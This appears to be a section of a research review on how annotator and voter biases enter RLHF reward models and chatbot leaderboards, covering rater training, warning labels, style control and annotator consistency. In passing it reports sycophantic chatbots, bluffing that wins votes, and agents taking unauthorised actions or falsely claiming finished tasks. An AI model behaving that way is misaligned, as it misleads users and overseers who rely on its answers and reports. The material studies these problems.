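For hedging, *Relying on the Unreliable* covers people's reactions, preference labels, a reward model and trained chatbots. But the people whose reactions it measured were not the annotators who supplied the labels. Its participants also decided whether to rely on an answer, not whether the chatbot was honest or knew the subject.

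This gap matters because separate studies could each confirm one step, yet the bias might still not reach the trained model in practice. Crowdworkers may overlook errors in confident answers, while a developer's better-paid annotators, with time to check sources, catch most of them. A reward model might learn a bias towards confidence, but automatic checks of correctness could outweigh it when the developer trains the chatbot.

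To study the whole chain, researchers would need to record each annotator's beliefs about the responses and fact-check the responses to see which beliefs were wrong. They would have to ask about beliefs when the annotator chooses because, as Wu found, later explanations can be unreliable. But asking could change the choice, as an error checklist seems to have changed the overall scores that Hosking and colleagues collected. The researchers would therefore also need a group of annotators who only choose, as annotators normally do, and a second reward model trained on that group's labels.

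## Ways to reduce the error

Developers can try to reduce these errors without waiting for such a study, for example by training raters or asking them a different question.

### Training raters and rewording the question

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) addressed the problem that people may not turn what they value into choices by the rule a learning algorithm assumes. This is a narrower problem than mistaken ideas about character. Participants compared short paths of a vehicle on a grid, where each move subtracted one point, a coin added one and reaching the goal added 50.

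Suppose the vehicle starts five squares from the goal. On one path, it takes three moves to fetch a coin and ends up six squares away. On the other, it drives three moves towards the goal and ends up two squares away. The first path has the better score so far (−2 against −3), but the second is the better decision because its final total is 45 instead of 42. An algorithm built on the assumption that people judge paths by the score so far will misinterpret someone who judges them by the quality of the decision.

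Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught ten people to choose by the score so far and another ten to choose by the quality of the decision. Both groups followed their intended rule more closely than ten untrained people did. Training did not always produce a better reward model, since the algorithm learned worse from the group trained on the score than from the untrained people. When other participants learned a rule in one game and applied it in another, only the score rule carried over significantly. The researchers suspect that working out the harder decision-quality rule had tired people.

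Changing only the question had smaller effects. Each group had nine people. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly but significantly towards the score-so-far rule. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a third wording significantly moved choices towards a rule the researchers had not intended. Rewording a question is easy, but a developer would have to test the effect.

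A developer could ask annotators which chatbot answer is more likely to be correct, instead of which is better. That might stop them from rewarding warmth when the developer wants accuracy, but it wouldn't help an annotator who thinks the confident answer is the correct one. In the driving game, the researchers had taught participants what every move was worth, and training changed how they used that knowledge. Annotators who misjudge a chatbot's honesty lack the equivalent knowledge.

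Developers can also check annotators' work and pay for quality. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves, since experts may have different but equally legitimate preferences. In their model, an annotator either considers a pair of responses carefully or picks one at random. If pay rises in line with measured quality, doubling the number of checked labels roughly halves the developer's loss from being unable to observe quality directly. This addresses carelessness but not consistent misjudgment, since an annotator who always mistakes a firm tone for knowledge would still earn the full bonus.

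### Warning people about flattery

A warning is meant to correct the rater's beliefs about the chatbot. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to take their side. Some saw no label, while others saw a banner above the chat throughout. The mildest banner said only that the chatbot was AI, not human. The second added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third also mentioned harm to people's relationships and well-being.

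The mildest banner, which resembles what some legislative proposals would require, had no detectable effect. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the other two changed people's ratings compared with no label.

| What participants rated | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
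| Its objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

The warnings were meant to correct people's inferences about the chatbot's character, and they did make people a little more sceptical of it. People still felt just as understood and cared for, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through those feelings. People may also accept that a chatbot can mislead others but doubt that it has misled them.

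I'm less sure that the chatbot's influence stayed the same than the paper's title suggests. Before the experiment, the researchers set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect of interest. The confidence intervals for participants' belief that they were right extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20, so the warnings could have had a useful effect that the study was too small to detect. The estimated reductions are also close in size to the fall in perceived objectivity. The evidence for unchanged influence is firmer for willingness to repair the conflict, at least with the longest warning, where the interval rules out an improvement of more than 0.09.

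A warning might do even less for preference labels. An annotator compares two answers, and under the Bradley-Terry model only the gap between their scores affects the choice. If a banner above both answers lowers the annotator's opinion of each by the same amount, the label won't change. The banner would have to make the annotator mark down the more flattering answer more than the other, but each person in this experiment saw only one chatbot.

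### Separate questions for separate qualities

A developer can also split annotation by the quality being judged, rather than ask one person for a single verdict on everything. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) recommends this because annotators can have three different roles. In "extension", they apply the developer's own preferences to cases the developer has no time to judge. In "evidence", they help establish a fact or what a community thinks. In "authority", they help decide how the system should behave, as representatives of the public.

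| Question | Annotators' role | Suitable annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extension | People who share or can apply the developer's preferences |
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | People with medical knowledge |
| Is it offensive to repeat a word from a song? | Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample of the community |
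| Should the chatbot take a stance on a disputed election? | Authority | A random, representative sample of the public |

The annotators' role also determines how to check their labels. Dropping annotators who disagree with the developer makes sense if they are extending the developer's preferences, but defeats the purpose if they are representing the public. Coyne criticises an early OpenAI project for telling annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without specifying whose standards to apply.

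Under this scheme, a chatbot's honesty looks like a question of fact, so judging it calls for annotators with relevant evidence. Knowing the subject isn't enough, because a doctor can see that a dose is wrong but usually can't tell from one answer whether the model was guessing, mistaken or hiding what it knew.

Coyne makes a conceptual argument and runs no experiment, but cites research in which labels for separate aspects worked better than overall ones. Splitting the labels costs more, and the developer still has to decide how much each quality counts towards the final reward.

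Asking separate questions about clarity and accuracy won't necessarily remove a halo effect, in which an annotator's general impression of an answer shifts both ratings. Suppose that impression adds T + q to each rating, where T is the effect of the answer's tone on every annotator and q is the annotator's own reaction. If T and q are independent of each other and of the answer's real qualities, they add var(T) + var(q) to the covariance of the two ratings. Having different people rate clarity and accuracy removes var(q), because their own reactions are unrelated, but the tone affects both groups equally, so var(T) remains.

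In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, an assertive tone still affected the error checks even though a separate group rated overall quality. A developer could try having a model rewrite every answer in the same neutral tone before raters check the facts, although the rewriting might introduce new errors.

#### Whether the labels measure anything

Ghafouri and colleagues think developers should ask an earlier question. Before deciding how to combine annotators' responses, they should find out whether the responses are preferences at all. They distinguish four kinds:

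- Non-attitudes, where the annotator has no preference but has to answer something. One person gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions.
- Constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out. One annotator gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.
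- Measurement artefacts, such as a score from someone who misread the task.
- Genuine preferences, which should stay much the same when the question comes up again or in different words.

Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, and fix the form or screen annotators to prevent artefacts. They examined 44 cases in PRISM where an annotator's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions depend on the researchers' reading of each exchange. They also cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common each kind is among labels in general.

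Surface wording also affected ratings in PluriHarms, a dataset about harmful prompts. When two prompts meant the same thing, 16.7 per cent of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 for harmfulness, but rated a rewording of it 0.

Inconsistent annotators also gave lower harm ratings on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a bias towards leniency. Random answers could produce the same pattern. Someone who picks numbers at random will average about 50, which looks lenient if careful annotators give most prompts 80.

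Consistency checks can miss the errors that matter most for judging character. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another, and each may apply their own meaning consistently. "Honest" could be as ambiguous, since one person may take it to mean that a chatbot doesn't deceive and another that what it says is true. Interviews with annotators could reveal these differences. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether filtering out inconsistent annotators produces better reward models.

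### Correcting the votes for style

Analysts can also leave the votes alone and adjust the ranking afterwards. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced this approach, called style control, on Chatbot Arena. The ordinary ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model to estimate a strength, s, for each chatbot. Style control adds a term for the difference in style between two answers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + g · z)).

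Here z is the difference in style and g is how strongly voters respond to it. For length, z is based on

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

In the LMSYS method, the difference between 20 and 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) counts for much more than the difference between 500 and 520. LMSYS puts each style difference on a common scale and estimates the models' strengths and the style coefficients together from the votes. The coefficient was 0.249 for length and between 0.019 and 0.031 for lists, headings and bold text.

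Suppose A beats B in 60 per cent of votes when A's answers are one unit longer on that scale. A 60 per cent chance has log-odds of 0.405. Length accounts for 0.249 of this, which leaves 0.156 for the difference in strength. The model therefore predicts that A would win 54 per cent of votes if the answers were equally long, and 48 per cent if A's were one unit shorter.

With all four style features included, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th in the August 2024 ranking and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

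#### Removing style that people rightly value

The main objection to style control is that it also removes what is good about a style. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and a longer answer may contain an explanation the reader needs. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better.

In the example, suppose 0.15 of the 0.249 reflects useful detail and the other 0.099 comes from voters mistaking length for quality. A fair correction would remove only the 0.099, leaving log-odds of 0.306, or a win rate of 58 per cent. The original 60 per cent would then be closer to the truth than the style-controlled 54 per cent.

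As with other preference data, the votes can't show how to divide the coefficient. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials. For example, it could measure how much voters reward padding by showing some of them a padded answer and others the same answer without the padding.

The same method is easier to defend for features unrelated to quality, such as which side of the screen an answer appears on. In May 2026 the site, now called Arena, began correcting some of its votes for a tendency to favour the answer on the left, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Scale AI corrects its leaderboard for loading time as well as length and formatting, although users may have good reason to value speed.

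The effect of style can also vary by task. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that the style coefficients were fairly stable over time. But in August 2025 the site went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model for its search leaderboard because, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style had different effects there.

#### Tone and emojis

In April 2025, Arena extended the method with "sentiment control", which added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified each chatbot's tone on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. After the correction, Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

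Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time, but this figure isn't adjusted for length, so some of those wins may be due to longer answers. Very negative answers also beat mildly negative ones 65 per cent of the time. Arena thinks this is because some users had asked for harshness, with requests such as "Roast me". A correction for tone could penalise a chatbot for giving those users what they asked for.

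Style control and sentiment control adjust only for measured features. Neither includes a measure of how certain an answer sounds, so a chatbot that bluffs in plain, neutral prose would keep its advantage. Both controls also correct the ranking without changing what voters believe about the chatbots. A developer could add a similar correction when training a reward model, but would risk overcorrecting, as happened with length in the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested.

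### Giving raters better evidence

Another approach is to show raters more than a single unchecked answer. Checked answers have the best experimental support, since Jones and colleagues' participants needed them to tell reliable advisers from unreliable ones. They may help much less with judging honesty, because the same participants still barely distinguished mistakes from deception. Dreyfuss and Raux's "black box" presentation also reduced overuse of an AI, but it changed how the AI looked rather than what people knew about its record.

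Showing each rater several outputs from the same model would address the tendency to generalise too far from one answer. Leaderboards already collect many outputs, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires at least 1,000 votes to list a model. But if each vote comes from a different person comparing one pair of answers, no rater learns what they would from reading many of the model's answers.

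There is little evidence on how seeing several outputs affects trait judgements. Chen and colleagues found that working through eight answers slightly weakened the impression left by a video about AI companions, but that impression concerned mental capacities rather than traits. Huang and Hadfi's raters each read five conversations and judged extraversion fairly well. No group read only one conversation, so we can't tell how much the other four helped.

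Showing raters several outputs would probably help most if someone had already checked the outputs for accuracy. For example, a page could show ten answers from one chatbot, six marked right and four marked wrong. If the chatbot sounded just as sure in the four wrong answers, a rater could learn that its confidence is little evidence that it is right. A developer could test this proposal by asking raters to predict how the chatbot will behave on new questions.

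Raters also need to compare models under the same conditions, which is difficult. Arena lets users continue a conversation after voting, with two new models that usually both receive the winning answer from the previous round. LMArena found that Google's Gemini models did worse in later rounds than in the first, and that the drop was smaller when the previous answer came from another Gemini model. Starting both models from the same text can therefore still favour one of them. In May 2026, Arena began correcting for a similar advantage in conversations that had started as ordinary chats.

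This evidence concerns votes, so using matched contexts to improve judgements of character is still a proposal. Matching can also hide real differences between models. Keeman and Keeman may have done this by instructing every model to be warm. A rater who wants to know how a model usually behaves should see its outputs under several sets of instructions, including those it will be given in actual use.

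Developers may be able to measure some traits without relying on raters' impressions. In October 2026, Arena launched an Alignment Index, which uses sessions with AI agents to measure failures such as unauthorised actions and falsely claiming to have finished a task. The index is closer to a record of honesty than a vote for the more pleasant answer is, but it also depends on choosing the right measure. Arena's separate score for how well agents respond to correction at first counted only whether an agent fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out. An agent that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to earn credit, and one that got everything right earned none. Arena changed the score in September 2026 to include turns that needed no correction.
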